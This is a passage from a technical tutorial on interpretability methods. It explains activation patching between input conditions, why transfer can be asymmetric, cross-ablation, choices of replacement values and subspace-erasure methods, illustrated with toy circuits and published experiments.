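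To separate the roles, the researchers took the 9 directions from a donor problem with the answer 52 and the 13 from one with the answer 57. The recipient was a third problem, such as 17 + 14. The model wrote 57 in 69.2% of trials and 52 in 3.7%. The probability of the shared first digit stayed at about 0.96, so a score based on that digit would have missed nearly all of this effect. When the researchers supplied the first digit themselves, the second-digit redirection rate reached 77.6%.

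It remains unclear whether the hidden directions represent the result of a calculation or a number the model is about to write, because prompts that only asked the model to repeat a number produced similar geometry. After alignment, these repetition prompts identified the right value in 65.1% of cases, compared with 57.9% between arithmetic conditions. A second model, Ministral-3-14B, reproduced the shared geometry and the effect on the second digit, but success for complete answers was much lower. That replication did not include the patches between text and images, so the evidence for the rise from 53.2% to 91.4% comes only from Gemma.

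### What a partial score supports

If the matched controls pass, partial transfer supports the claim that the two conditions' representations overlap enough for directions found in one to change the feature in the other, but not the claim that the representations are identical.

A recovery of 53% also does not mean that the conditions share 53% of a mechanism. In text, the subspaces for addition and subtraction had an overlap of 0.45, measured as the average squared cosine between them. If all their directions mattered equally and the toy model held, reuse would move the logits by 45% of the full amount. Yet reuse between operations recovered 77.3% of the native success rate. The directions that matter most may overlap more than the rest, and success rates do not rise in proportion to logits. Recovery also depends on the random starting points used to train the two subspaces. From typed to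 pictured addition, it ranged from 24.5% to 35.5% across different starting points.

A low partial score is equally poor evidence for separate mechanisms. The average score for typed to pictured addition was 30.3%, but a rotation and a scale raised it to 79.1%. In Wessel's experiment, the missing effect was in other attention heads. Before concluding that two conditions use separate mechanisms, a researcher would need to try a reasonable alignment and a more complete patch, and show that both methods work within each condition.

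An accurate summary of the Gemma result before alignment would report recovery separately for patching into images (30% to 53%) and into text (60% to 69%), because the average hides the difference. The angle $\theta$ between the two feature directions cannot explain that difference by itself, since $\cos^2\theta$ is the same both ways.

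## Asymmetric transfer: why one direction can work better than the other

A patch supplies part of one activation, and the recipient run supplies everything else, including the other directions, the other token positions and the attention patterns. Transfer from A to B therefore depends on what B's runs do with a value as well as on how A encodes it. Even if A and B store a feature along the same direction with the same code, a patch may work from A to B but not from B to A. Two small circuits show how this can happen.

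### A missing partner and a second copy

Let $x$ be a feature that is 0 or 1 in both conditions. The network raises the score of an answer only when $x$ and another signal $y$ are both on:

$$z=\max(0,\;x+y-1).$$

The signal $y$ might indicate that the prompt calls for a calculation. In condition A it is always 1, so $z$ equals $x$. In condition B it is always 0, so $z$ stays at 0 and the network computes its answer another way. Copying $x=1$ from a B run into an A run with $x=0$ raises $z$ from 0 to 1. Copying $x=1$ from an A run into a B run has no effect. The successful patch shows that B represents $x$ in a form that A can use, but B does not use it.

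Now suppose that the network needs only one of two signals, $x$ or a copy $x'$:

$$z=1-\max(0,\;1-x-x').$$

In A the copy $x'$ is always 0, so $x$ alone decides the output. In B both signals carry the value, so patching only $x$ can change the output from 0 to 1, because one signal is enough, but not from 1 to 0, because $x'$ is still 1. With equal numbers of each kind of pair, the patch succeeds in 100% of cases when A is the recipient and 50% when B is. A patch between two B runs also succeeds in only 50% of cases, so the lower score comes from using B as the recipient, not from a difference between the codes.

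Heimersheim and Nanda call these two structures an AND gate and an OR gate. Their invented "Nobel Peace" circuit is an AND gate, so denoising missed some of its parts. With an OR gate, restoring either input in a corrupted run is enough to recover the output, but corrupting only one input in a clean run leaves the output intact. In both gates, the effect of a patch depends on the other input's state in the run being patched. The same is true of patches between text and images.

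Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, add a third structure, the ADDER, in which each input contributes independently. Their toy network has two attention heads, and its ADDER outputs $x+1.5y$. The table shows how patching $x$ from 0 to 1 affects each gate's output.

| Gate | Output if the other input is 0 | Output if the other input is 1 |
|---|---|---|
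| AND | stays at 0 | rises from 0 to 1 |
| OR | rises from 0 to 1 | stays at 1 |
| ADDER | rises from 0 to 1 | rises from 1.5 to 2.5 |

Only the ADDER responds by the same amount in both recipients.

Chen and colleagues used the difference between noising and denoising to classify connections in GPT-2 small, using sentences where the model has to supply the correct one of two names. They labelled a connection AND if only noising found it, OR if only denoising did, and ADDER if both did. To check the labels, they removed one or two connections into the same component. Removing two AND connections did about as much damage as removing one, and removing a single OR connection did little. The two searches need to return circuits of similar size, or the method mislabels some ADDER connections as AND or OR.

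In this network, AND gates mostly joined heads with different functions, while OR gates joined heads with the same function. If other tasks follow this pattern, a missing partner is likely to be a different kind of information, such as the instruction, while a masking copy is more likely to lie in components that do the same job as the patched one.

*Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports a case of masking. It studied whether text tokens pick up information about an image. Patching in text tokens from a run on another image did not override the image still in the model's input. It then replaced the image with uniform noise and patched in the text tokens from a run on the original image, across all layers. Accuracy was at least 81.9% on every task, so the text tokens held enough information to produce the answer. The intact image had hidden this in the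 first test.

### Unequal starting points and ceilings

The same change in logits can affect the model's output by very different amounts. Heimersheim and Nanda note that adding 2 to an answer's logit can raise its probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. If the model is less certain about pictures than about typed sums, a patch may change more answers for pictures even though it moves the logits by the same amount. General damage can also favour one direction. The recipient run starts with a high logit for its own answer, so a patch that merely disrupts the run lowers that logit and improves the logit difference. Patching will then appear to work better in the direction where the recipient run is more easily disrupted.

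Normalised recovery corrects for how easy a condition is to steer, but it can also create an asymmetry that the raw effects lack. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) reports transfers between language models and vision models trained without text. The researchers rotated activation vectors from one kind of model into the other, then divided their effect by that of the receiver's own vectors. This recovery was 0.26 into the vision models and 0.44 into the language models. The receivers' own vectors changed the logits by 9.64 nats in the vision models and 6.89 in the language models. Multiplying gives raw transfer effects of about 2.5 nats into vision and 3.0 into language, so most of the gap in recovery comes from the larger denominator for the vision models.

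When performance on an input is already near its ceiling, patching may not improve it even if the two inputs share a feature. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Reveals Shared Causal Subspaces in Brain-to-Speech Decoders*, Maghsoudi, Mishra and Dutta (2026) studied networks that reconstruct speech from brain recordings. One participant spoke, mimed and imagined the same 100 sentences. Patching in activations from spoken sentences improved the reconstruction of mimed and imagined ones, but no patch improved the reconstruction of spoken ones. The researchers suggest that spoken sentences provide richer information because the participant could hear them.

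That explanation is plausible, but there are at least two others. Speech that people only mime or imagine is harder to decode, so those reconstructions probably had more room to improve. Each target condition also had its own trained decoder, so reversing the patch changed the network that received it as well as swapping the donor and recipient inputs.

### Different signal sizes

Suppose that text (A) and images (B) encode numbers along the same direction, but the difference between two numbers is 1 unit long in text and 0.65 in images. Each condition's later computation expects differences of its own size. Inserting the text difference into an image run gives

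$$\frac{1}{0.65}\approx 1.54$$

times the normal image shift. Inserting the image difference into a text run gives only 0.65 of the normal text shift.

The effect of these shifts on the output depends on the code. If the output only has to choose between two answers, the larger shift is more likely to change the answer. Suppose a recipient has a logit margin of −6, and a full native shift would bring it to +2. A shift 0.65 times as large leaves the margin at −0.8, so the answer stays the same, while one 1.54 times as large brings it to about +6.3. For a recipient that starts at −4 and would normally reach +4, both shifts are enough to change the answer. The asymmetry would therefore appear only on the harder items.

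If numbers lay along a straight line, both directions would fail, and the errors would reveal a mismatch in scale. For a change from 31 to 52, the text step would make an image run overshoot to about 63, and the image step would make a text run undershoot to about 45. A researcher who counted only the donor's exact answer would see two failures, although one scale factor and its inverse would correct both.

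A mismatch in size can also produce a false positive. *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (2026) patched between language models trained on different languages, using prompts about capital cities. With a fitted linear map that included a constant term, the change in the donor capital's log-probability came from a uniform shift, not from transfer of the donor's country. The paper left this map out of its main results and used a rotation instead. Comparing the patch's length with that of a native patch, or checking whether the donor's capital gains more than other capitals, can reveal this problem.

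### When one mechanism contains the other

In the one-dimensional case, the $\cos^2\theta$ rule gives equal transfer both ways, so an inequality needs another cause. Subspaces of different dimensions are one possibility. Let $P_A$ and $P_B$ be the projections onto the two subspaces, with dimensions $k_A$ and $k_B$. If differences between inputs spread evenly over each condition's own subspace, and the output is equally sensitive to all its directions, reuse gives on average

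$$\text{into B: }\frac{\operatorname{tr}(P_AP_B)}{k_B},\qquad
\text{into A: }\frac{\operatorname{tr}(P_AP_B)}{k_A}$$

of the native logit movement. Suppose A uses a plane and B uses only one direction in that plane. The trace is then 1, so A's subspace recovers the full effect in B, but B's recovers only half of the effect in A. Here, one condition's mechanism contains the other's.

Juan and colleagues found that image subspaces recovered 57.7% of the effect in text, but text subspaces recovered only 33.4% in images. Dimension alone cannot explain this gap, because they used 22 dimensions in every condition. Signal size is only a possible cause, because they took the donors from the destination condition when they reused a subspace. Some directions may also matter more in one condition than in the other, which would make transfer asymmetric even between subspaces of equal dimension.

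### When the patch is too weak in one direction

Patching at a single site may work better in one direction than in the other. Suppose a model computes the value of a sum written as text by layer 12, but computes the value of a sum shown in an image only by layer 20. A patch at layer 15 can then copy the text value into an image run, but the image run does not yet have a complete value to copy into a text run.

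Whether one direction works better can depend on the layer. *Represented but misread* (2026) patched activations in both directions between base language models and their fine-tuned versions. In one pair, patching the fine-tuned model's activations into the base model at the positions after the text had an effect from layer 4 onward. In the opposite direction, the base model's activations restored the fine-tuned model's score only partly at layers 6 to 12 but fully at layers 14 to 20. Testing only layer 8 would have shown a weakness in one direction that disappears at later layers.

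The patches into the base model also overshot. At layer 12, they lowered its score to −0.48, below the fine-tuned model's own score of −0.04. The researchers conclude that such hybrid runs can produce effects that neither original model has. A larger effect in one direction therefore does not always mean better transfer, and the patched score should be compared with the donor model's own score.

### A copying experiment with rare and common words

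Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) found a consistent asymmetry and then tested whether it reflected different mechanisms (*Many Circuits, One Mechanism*). They gave five Pythia language models (70 million to 1.4 billion parameters) sequences of unrelated words. When the first five words appeared again, the model had to produce the word that had followed them. The task was the same throughout, but the words came from four frequency bands in the models' training data.

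The team used an automated search to find a circuit for each band, meaning a set of connections between components that is enough to do most of the task. They then tested each circuit on words from other bands, with every connection outside the circuit carrying activations from a corrupted prompt. This tests whether one band's circuit works on another band's inputs, but it does not copy a feature value between bands.

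Circuits from the two rarer bands worked better on common words than circuits from the two commoner bands worked on rare words. The gap ranged from 4.7 percentage points in the 410M model to 20.4 in the 1.4B model. But rare words were also harder for some circuits from their own band. Dividing each score by the average for circuits from the destination bands, tested on their own words, gives the last two columns:

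| Model | Rare circuits on common words | Common circuits on rare words | Rare to common, normalised | Common to rare, normalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 43.1% | 29.3% | 0.89 | 0.99 |
| 160M | 91.8% | 86.1% | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| 410M | 96.5% | 91.7% | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| 1B | 92.5% | 83.4% | 0.99 | 0.91 |
| 1.4B | 92.1% | 71.7% | 1.02 | 0.86 |

Normalising reverses the gap in the 70M model, nearly closes it in the 160M model, and leaves it large in the 1.4B model. Even without intervention, the 70M model copied only 30% of words correctly in the rarest band, compared with 67% in the most common band.

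Bayat Makou and colleagues' first explanation was that the circuits for rare words contain the circuits for common words. In the four larger models, the rare-word circuits were bigger, and they included a larger share of the common-word connections than the common-word circuits did of theirs. In the 1.4B model, circuits for the rarest band had 2,567 connections on average, compared with 2,024 for the most common band. Rare words may therefore need everything common words need and something more.

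Later tests did not support a special mechanism for rare words. When the researchers added the connections found for only one band to the core shared by all the circuits, those connections helped the other bands 81% to 97% as much as the band they came from. Most of them did not reappear when the researchers repeated the search on new words from the same band. In the 1.4B model, only 21% to 27% of a band's connections appeared in all three searches, yet the resulting circuits worked equally well on one another's data. The search apparently selected from interchangeable routes and kept more of them for rare words.

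The team also patched whole activations between bands in the full model. In the four larger models, the patched run gave the donor's word at least 94% of the time, and success rates for patches between bands and within a band differed by at most 0.4 percentage points. This is limited evidence against separate mechanisms, because the patches were at the last position and mostly in late layers, such as layer 23 of 24 in the 410M model. The finding that supposedly special connections helped every band is stronger evidence.

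The asymmetry also did not generalise to a second task, in which the models had to choose "is" or "are" to match a subject despite a nearer noun of the opposite number. The gap reversed in four of the five models, by 1.9 to 10.2 points, and circuits for rare words were no longer consistently larger. Bayat Makou and colleagues therefore attribute the original asymmetry to the size of the circuits in the copying task. The extracted circuits did differ, but this is not evidence that the models process rare and common words differently.

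### Finding the cause of an asymmetric result

The checks below start with the ones that need the fewest new runs.

1. **Normalise.** Compute normalised recovery for each direction, keep the raw scores beside it, and check that the native patches work in both conditions.

2. **Test the difference between the directions.** Resample the same value pairs for both directions and compute an interval for $\tau_{A\to B}-\tau_{B\to A}$. Comparing two separate intervals by eye can mislead. In the invented experiment with recoveries of 0.60 ± 0.12 and 0.82 ± 0.16, the intervals overlap, but the difference is 0.22 ± 0.20 if the runs are independent, which just excludes zero. Uncertainty in the native scores would widen the interval.

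3. **Rescale.** Measure the native differences in both conditions and multiply the patch by their ratio, using the inverse for the other direction. If the gap closes on held-out pairs, signal size was the cause. A sweep over patch strengths shows whether the weaker direction catches up or levels off.

4. **Restore the missing context.** Patch the suspected partner signal together with the feature, and patch the partner alone as a control. For a suspected second copy, patch both copies or neutralise the one outside the patch, as the experiment with noise images did. Trying other layers and positions belongs here too.

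5. **Swap recipients.** Insert the same donor activation into recipients from both conditions, then do the same with a donor from the other condition. All other settings, including the network, should stay fixed.

A significant transfer from A to B and an insignificant one from B to A are not enough to establish an asymmetry, so the second check needs to compare the two directly. The subject–verb experiment illustrates this. In the 410M model, circuits did 1.9 percentage points better on their own band when the other connections carried activations from corrupted prompts, which was statistically significant. When those connections carried zeros instead, the advantage was only 0.2 points and not significant. Yet Bayat Makou and colleagues found no significant difference between the two methods when they compared them directly.

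The last check produces four success rates, and their pattern narrows down the cause:

| A into A | B into A | A into B | B into B | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| high | high | low | low | B does not use the site, or a second copy masks the patch |
| high | low | high | low | B's value is weak or incomplete at the site |
| high | low | low | high | The codes differ, or the patch does not align them correctly |
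| high | high | low | high | A can use both conditions' values, but B can use only its own |

The AND circuit gives the pattern in the first row. The OR circuit gives the same pattern if the test uses only changes from 1 to 0.

### What one-way transfer supports

The last row of the table is the clearest case of one-way transfer, because patches within each condition succeed and only patches from A into B fail. If this asymmetry persists after rescaling and restoring context, and the matched controls pass, the researcher can claim that B's values are usable in A at that site. For example, image values might be able to set the answer to a typed sum. This would help someone who wants to steer text runs with image activations, but it doesn't guarantee that text activations can steer image runs.

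If B's values work in A, that does not establish a mutual code, because A's values must also work in B. The later computation in A may work with more than one code, as it seemed to for the relations that Opiełka and colleagues patched between prompt formats.

Failure to transfer in one direction does not establish that the two inputs use separate codes, just as a low partial score does not. Unequal damage from ablation would not settle the question by itself.

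Bayat Makou and colleagues' positive control gives stronger evidence for separate mechanisms because it shows selective damage as well as failed transfer. They trained small transformers to follow one of two rules, depending on the first token: copy a word from the prompt, or answer from a memorised table. In six models, removing the attention heads after the first layer impaired copying but not the memorised answers, and removing the MLPs in the same layers did the opposite. Connections specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other, with an average transfer of −0.06, compared with 0.81 to 0.97 for the frequency bands.

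## Joint ablation: removing the feature and testing both inputs

Patching cannot show whether the model needs the feature, so a claim that two inputs share it also has to pass an ablation test. Cross-ablation is the best version for this. The researcher finds the subspace that carries a feature in text, removes it from runs on images, and measures the damage, then repeats the test with text and images swapped.

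### The procedure

For numbers in text and images, the steps are:

1. On training inputs, average the text activations for each answer and take the leading principal components of these averages. They form the columns of a matrix $B$, which plays the same role as $R$ in the patching formulas.
2. Also on training inputs, compute the average image activation $\mu$ at the same layer and position.
3. Run the model on held-out images and replace each activation $x$ with

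$$x' = x - BB^\top(x-\mu).$$

4. Subtract the accuracy after the edit from the accuracy before it. The difference is the damage.
5. Repeat the measurement with the images' own subspace and with random subspaces of the same dimension.
6. Exchange the roles of text and images.

After the edit, every image has the same coordinates inside the subspace, namely those of the average image. Nothing outside the subspace changes.

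The mean has to come from the condition under test. In the earlier parity example with an offset, the coordinate is −1 or +1 in text and +1 or +3 in images. The image mean, 2, is halfway between the two image values, so it favours neither parity. The text mean, 0, is below both image values, so setting the coordinate to 0 on images could make the model treat every image as even, or disturb later layers in some other way.

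The two comparisons in step 5 provide a scale for the damage, as in normalised recovery for patches. If removing the text subspace lowers accuracy on images by 0.60, removing the images' own subspace lowers it by 0.80, and removing a random subspace lowers it by 0.05, then the text subspace accounts for $(0.60-0.05)/(0.80-0.05) = 73\%$ as much damage beyond the random baseline as the images' own subspace.

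Damage from ablation is also informative only if performance was better than a trivial guess beforehand. Cho, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Natural Images Untangles Number Sense*, used the same formula to study whether image networks keep the number of dots in a picture separate from the proportion of white ones. They removed the subspace for one quantity and measured the error of a linear decoder for the other. For an untrained EfficientNet-B0, the damage to number was exactly zero, but this was not evidence of separation because the decoder was already off by 9.36 dots on average, compared with 7.48 for always guessing the median. The researchers therefore treated damage as uninterpretable wherever the decoder did no better than that guess.

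### Why cross-ablation is the stricter test

Suppose that parity lies along a direction $u$ in text and a perpendicular direction $v$ in images. Removing $u$ from text and $v$ from images ruins the answers for both, even though they share no feature. Removing a subspace estimated from text and images together can also harm both, because it may contain both $u$ and $v$. Cross-ablation, which removes $v$ from text and $u$ from images, causes no damage here because neither input uses the other's direction.

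*Unveiling Language-Specific Features in Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports that removing a language's two most specific features raised the model's prediction error much more in that language than in others. A researcher who removed the French features and tested only French, then removed the Spanish features and tested only Spanish, would find damage in both languages even though the features are largely language-specific.

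Counting the units two conditions share does not show that both depend on those units. Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025), in *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, identified the 1% of units in seven language models that responded most strongly to each of 67 grammatical phenomena. Setting a phenomenon's own units to zero lowered accuracy on it by an average of 7.61%, compared with 1.68% for random units. Different kinds of agreement, such as subject–verb and determiner–noun, shared 15% to 23% of their units, while agreement and other phenomena shared 6% to 8%. But the drop in accuracy could have come from the 77% to 85% of units that different kinds of agreement did not share. Removing the subject–verb units and testing determiner–noun agreement would address this. Kryvosheieva and colleagues describe their analyses as primarily correlational.

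It also matters whether the test measures a probe's performance or the model's own output. *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts* (2025) removed features that were influential in many languages and measured probes for grammatical concepts. In Llama 3, removing all the multilingual features lowered the probes' performance to 61%, and removing only the most multilingual quarter lowered it almost as far, to 64%. This is good evidence that the model stores the concepts in the same features for many languages, but it does not show that the model needs those features to write grammatical text, because the figures don't measure the model's own output.

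When two directions overlap partly, simple geometry gives the expected damage. Let an image activation be $x = \mu + cv$, where $c$ carries the value, and let the output depend on the coordinate along $v$. Removing a text direction $u$ at an angle $\theta$ to $v$ leaves

$$v^\top(x'-\mu) = c\,(1-\cos^2\theta) = c\sin^2\theta.$$

Cross-ablation therefore removes the same share of the signal, $\cos^2\theta$, that patching along $u$ would transfer. At 45 degrees half of the signal remains, and at 20 degrees 12% does. If the feature has only two values, even 12% may be enough for the right answer, because $c$ keeps its sign. Accuracy can then stay at 100% with most of the signal removed, so the change in logits is worth reporting too. With a hundred values, shrinking the signal moves neighbouring values closer together, so the model starts making mistakes sooner.

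Cho and colleagues tested the effect of the angle directly by altering the activations of twelve trained image networks so that the angle between the number and proportion subspaces changed by up to 15 degrees in either direction. Cross-ablation did less damage when the angle was larger and more when it was smaller, but the accuracy of decoders before ablation hardly changed. Decoding accuracy is therefore weak evidence of whether two quantities depend on the same directions.

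### What to put in place of the removed value

A network has no "blank" activation, so every ablation writes something into the subspace. The general formula is

$$x' = x - BB^\top x + Bc,$$

where $c$ holds the new coordinates. The common choices are:

| Replacement | New coordinates $c$ | What it removes | What it can disturb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | $0$ | The value and the average level | Later layers that expect the usual average |
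| Mean | $B^\top\mu$ | The value only | Little, unless the average is a point no input comes near |
| Resampled | Those of another input from the same condition | The input's own value | The answer, because a wrong value takes its place |
| Optimised | The constant that gives the lowest loss | The value and the average level | As little as any constant can |

*Thinking Sparks!* (2025) explains that zero ablation removes both a component's average output and its variation around that average, whereas mean ablation removes only the variation. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that there is no reason to expect zero to be a neutral state. Resampling keeps the coordinates realistic, but the replacement values must come from the same condition, because using values from the other condition would make the edit a patch between conditions.

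Li and Janson's *Optimal ablation for interpretability* divides the damage from ablation into two parts. Deletion is the loss of information about the input. Spoofing is the harm done by the replacement, which may make the model treat the input as a different one, or may conflict with the rest of the activation in a way that did not occur in training. Only deletion is evidence of necessity. To reduce spoofing, they search for the constant that keeps the model's predictions closest to the original ones. No input-independent replacement can do less damage on average, so any extra damage from zero, mean or resampled values must be spoofing.

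They measured how much this matters in GPT-2 small, using the two-name sentences from the earlier patching experiments. For the median component, the optimised constant did 33.0% as much damage as mean ablation, 17.7% as much as resampling and 11.1% as much as zero ablation. Most of the damage from the usual methods was therefore not due to missing information.

Other comparisons found less sensitivity to the choice of replacement value. In *Through the Looking Glass* (2026), choosing between zero, mean and resampled values changed a measure of necessity by at most seven points. The choice mattered far more when the researchers kept only a circuit and replaced everything else. The prediction then survived in 33% of cases with zeros and in 3% with resampled values. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) reports that its ranking of attention heads stayed stable under four kinds of replacement. So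 the choice may not change which component looks most important, but it can greatly change how important each one looks. This matters for cross-ablation because it depends on comparing amounts of damage.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, show why the amount is hard to control. They compare a true statement with a false version of it and place every replacement on a scale on which +1 is the neuron's normal activation, 0 is the midpoint between the two statements and −1 is the other statement's activation. If the activations are $a$ and $a'$, with midpoint $m$, a replacement $r$ has the dose

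$$\lambda = \frac{2(m-r)}{a'-a}.$$

If a neuron has activation 3 on the true statement and 5 on the false one, setting it to zero gives the true statement a dose of $2\times4/2 = +4$, which strengthens the neuron's signal for "true" instead of removing it. The false statement gets a dose of −4, far beyond a complete reversal. Replacing the activation with its mean over a dataset is neutral on average but not for every pair. If the mean is 4, a pair with activations 4.3 and 4.5 also receives a dose of +4 or −4, because the gap is so small.

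The same procedure can therefore perturb text and images by different amounts. For cross-ablation, the condition's own mean is a sensible default. Repeating the test with an optimised constant shows how much of the damage came from spoofing.

### Removing one direction or many

The easiest direction to ablate is the one that a linear probe uses to read the feature. In Jiang's two-coordinate example, $h=(y,y)$, deleting one copy of $y$ doesn't hurt performance if later layers read the other, but performance collapses if they read the deleted copy. Neither result shows whether the network can perform the task without $y$, because one copy remains in both cases.

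Jiang checked for surviving copies by refitting the probe in small networks that had to track a state, such as whether a string of bits contains an odd or even number of ones so far. In a four-layer Mamba, a network that updates a running state instead of using attention, the original probe predicted this parity with 0.987 accuracy. After Jiang removed that probe's direction, a new probe reached 0.988.

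To remove more of the feature, Jiang used iterative nullspace projection (INLP). The researcher trains a probe, removes its direction, trains another on what remains, and repeats until no linear probe beats guessing or a preset limit is reached. The model then runs with all of these directions removed. Jiang reports the drop in accuracy as a share of the model's original above-chance accuracy, alongside the drop from removing the same number of random directions.

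After further training on parity, two pretrained models lost most of their ability at the task when the subspace was removed. Performance fell by 0.71 for Pythia-160M and 0.89 for Mamba-130M, compared with 0.024 and 0.013 for random subspaces of equal size. Removing a single direction from the same Mamba had lowered performance by only 0.02%, which would have suggested that the model did not need the information.

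The results varied widely over four training runs, with standard deviations of 0.35 and 0.19. The erasure was also incomplete, even with up to 256 of 768 dimensions removed. New probes still reached 0.54 in Pythia and 0.64 in Mamba, where guessing gives 0.50, and only 4 of the 16 pretrained runs fell to chance. Jiang therefore regards the measured losses as lower bounds on the losses that complete erasure would cause. This holds only if the removed directions carried nothing else the model needed.

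INLP also removes only what a linear probe can detect. In one run of the four-layer Mamba, removing 23 directions lowered a new probe's score to 0.514, yet the model solved the task as well as before. The parity may have survived in a non-linear form. Jiang cites earlier work in which erasure that hid a value from one non-linear probe did not hide it from another, so there is no general way to certify that a value is gone.

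Removing many directions brings the opposite risk, that the edit destroys too much. When Jiang's small networks tracked the depth of nested brackets, INLP removed 100 of the 128 directions, the most it was allowed. Removing a random subspace of that size caused a drop of between 0.31 and 0.64. With 32 directions, the comparison was much clearer for the transformer, with a drop of 0.83 for INLP and 0.04 for a random subspace.

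Methods based on averages need far fewer directions. For each value of a feature, mean projection removes the direction from the average of all other examples to the average of the examples with that value. In the two-coordinate example, the averages for $y=0$ and $y=1$ are $(0,0)$ and $(1,1)$, so mean projection removes the diagonal, which erases both copies. LEACE also uses the labels to choose its directions, and it provably leaves no linear information about the feature.

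In *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) compared the three methods on BERT, an older language model. They removed the grammatical role of each word, which has 41 possible values. Before removal, a probe read the role with about 77% accuracy and BERT predicted 94.1% of words correctly.

| Method | Directions removed | Probe accuracy afterwards | Words predicted | Words predicted after random removal |
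|---|---|---|---|---|
| INLP | 779 | 9.7% | 8.7% | 4.7% |
| Mean projection | 41 | 14.3% | 79.5% | 94.0% |
| LEACE | 41 | 14.3% | 86.8% | 93.7% |

INLP, mean projection and LEACE all brought the probe's accuracy close to 11.4%, which it would get by always guessing the most common role. INLP nearly destroyed BERT's word prediction, but removing the same number of random directions did even more harm, so this result is no evidence that BERT uses grammatical roles. Mean projection and LEACE did much less damage than INLP, but clearly more than the corresponding random removal. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues then gave the model the correct roles back as explicit labels. Accuracy returned to about 97% after mean projection and LEACE, but only to 87% after INLP, which had evidently removed other information too.

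Erasing too many directions is especially misleading when testing for a shared feature, because removing a text subspace with hundreds of directions will harm the model's processing of images whatever the subspace contains. The researcher should find the smallest subspace whose removal stops a newly trained probe from reading the value in text, before removing that subspace from images. If a new probe can still read the value in images, the image representations contain at least one copy outside the text subspace.

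### A bilingual model with one subspace and two codes

Riemenschneider and Frank (2026), in *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry*, ran cross-ablation on small transformers they had trained from scratch, so they knew exactly what connected the two conditions. The conditions were two invented languages for arithmetic. Each had its own tokens for the numbers 0 to 112, the operations and the equals sign, but they shared the rest of the network. The languages also had no output tokens in common, so a feature could not appear to be shared merely because it raised the score of the same token in both.

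The basic task was addition modulo 113, where counting returns to 0 after 112, so 60 + 60 = 7. The researchers trained the models on 30% of all pairs of numbers and tested them on the rest. They analysed 20 models that got at least 98% of the held-out problems right in both languages. Networks like these are known to represent numbers as positions on circles, like hours on a clock face, and to add by rotating around the circles.

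The researchers averaged the activations at the equals sign for each answer and took the eight leading directions in each language. The two subspaces almost coincided, as the average cosine of the angles between them was 0.944, compared with 0.211 for random subspaces of a 128-dimensional activation.

Riemenschneider and Frank then used the mean-preserving formula to remove four kinds of subspace at two sites: before the MLP, where further computation remains, and at the end, where only the conversion to answers is left. The table shows the drop in addition accuracy for models trained only on addition and for models that also learned to pick the larger of two numbers ("max").

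| Subspace removed | Addition alone, before MLP | Addition alone, end | With max, before MLP | With max, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The language's own | 0.958 | 0.992 | 0.984 | 0.984 |
| The other language's | 0.928 | 0.989 | 0.983 | 0.979 |
| Same language, separately trained model | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.114 | 0.229 |
| Random | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.100 | 0.234 |

In the models trained on addition alone, removing the other language's subspace was almost as harmful as removing the language's own. Removing the other language's subspace at the end of the network reduced accuracy from nearly perfect to about chance. The result from removing it before the MLP is more informative about the computation, because removal at the end tests only the output layer.

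The result does not depend on choosing exactly eight directions. In the same models, cross-ablation before the MLP reduced performance by 0.601 with four directions, 0.928 with eight and 0.993 with sixteen. However, larger subspaces inevitably remove more, and the random and separate-model controls used only eight directions.

The separately trained models were meant to test whether any network that learns addition ends up with the same directions. Their subspaces overlapped with those of the tested models by only 0.216, about as much as random ones, so in practice they served as a second random control. Both controls are also smaller edits than the main one. Eight random directions contain on average 6% of the variation in a 128-dimensional activation, whereas the answer subspace was chosen for how much the activations vary along it. Jiang addressed this problem for single directions by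 comparing them with random ones along which the activations varied about as much. Those controls lowered relative accuracy by at most 0.004, so variance alone did not explain the damage in that experiment.

### Why the numbers did not line up

Although the two languages shared a subspace, the same number corresponded to different activations in each. After each language's mean was subtracted, the average activations for the same answer in the two languages had a cosine similarity of only 0.015. Riemenschneider and Frank also tried to read one language's answers with the other's output tokens, a test they call cross-readout. It gave the right number 1.1% of the time, compared with 0.9% for guessing.

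The explanation lies in the task. Imagine renaming the numbers in one language, with one rule $\sigma$ for numbers in the question and another rule $\tau$ for answers. Every addition remains correct if

$$\sigma(x)=kx+\delta,\qquad \tau(x)=kx+2\delta \pmod{113},$$

for any shift $\delta$ and any multiplier $k$ other than 0, because

$$(ka+\delta)+(kb+\delta)=k(a+b)+2\delta.$$

For example, with $k=1$ and $\delta=1$, 3 + 4 = 7 becomes 4 + 5 = 9, which is also true. On the clock face, this moves all the labels round without changing the clock. There are 113 shifts and 112 multipliers, giving 12,656 renamings, and the training data contain no translations to show which one is right. A network can therefore use one clock for both languages and put the labels in different places.

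This describes what the task allows and does not prove that one of these 12,656 renamings connects the two languages in a particular trained model. But it does predict which numbers should correspond when the task changes, and Riemenschneider and Frank tested that prediction with other combinations of operations.

With subtraction, the shift cancels: $(ka+\delta)-(kb+\delta)=k(a-b)$. The answer 0 therefore stays 0 under every renaming, while other answers can still change. When max is also included, the same rule must apply to questions and answers because $\max(a,a)=a$, and that rule must keep the numbers in order. The only rule that does this leaves every number unchanged.

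| Training tasks | Possible renamings | Answers they all leave in place | Cosine for same answer | Cross-readout of 0 | Cross-readout of other answers | Cross-ablation damage at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 12,656 | none | 0.015 | 0.016 | 0.011 | 0.989 |
| Addition, learned twice | 12,656 | none | 0.003 | 0.055 | 0.012 | 0.985 |
| Subtraction | 12,656 | 0 | −0.008 | 0.775 | 0.011 | 0.988 |
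| Addition and subtraction | 112 | 0 | 0.039 | 0.658 | 0.006 | 0.935 |
| Addition and max | 1 | all | 0.843 | 0.273 | 0.123 | 0.979 |

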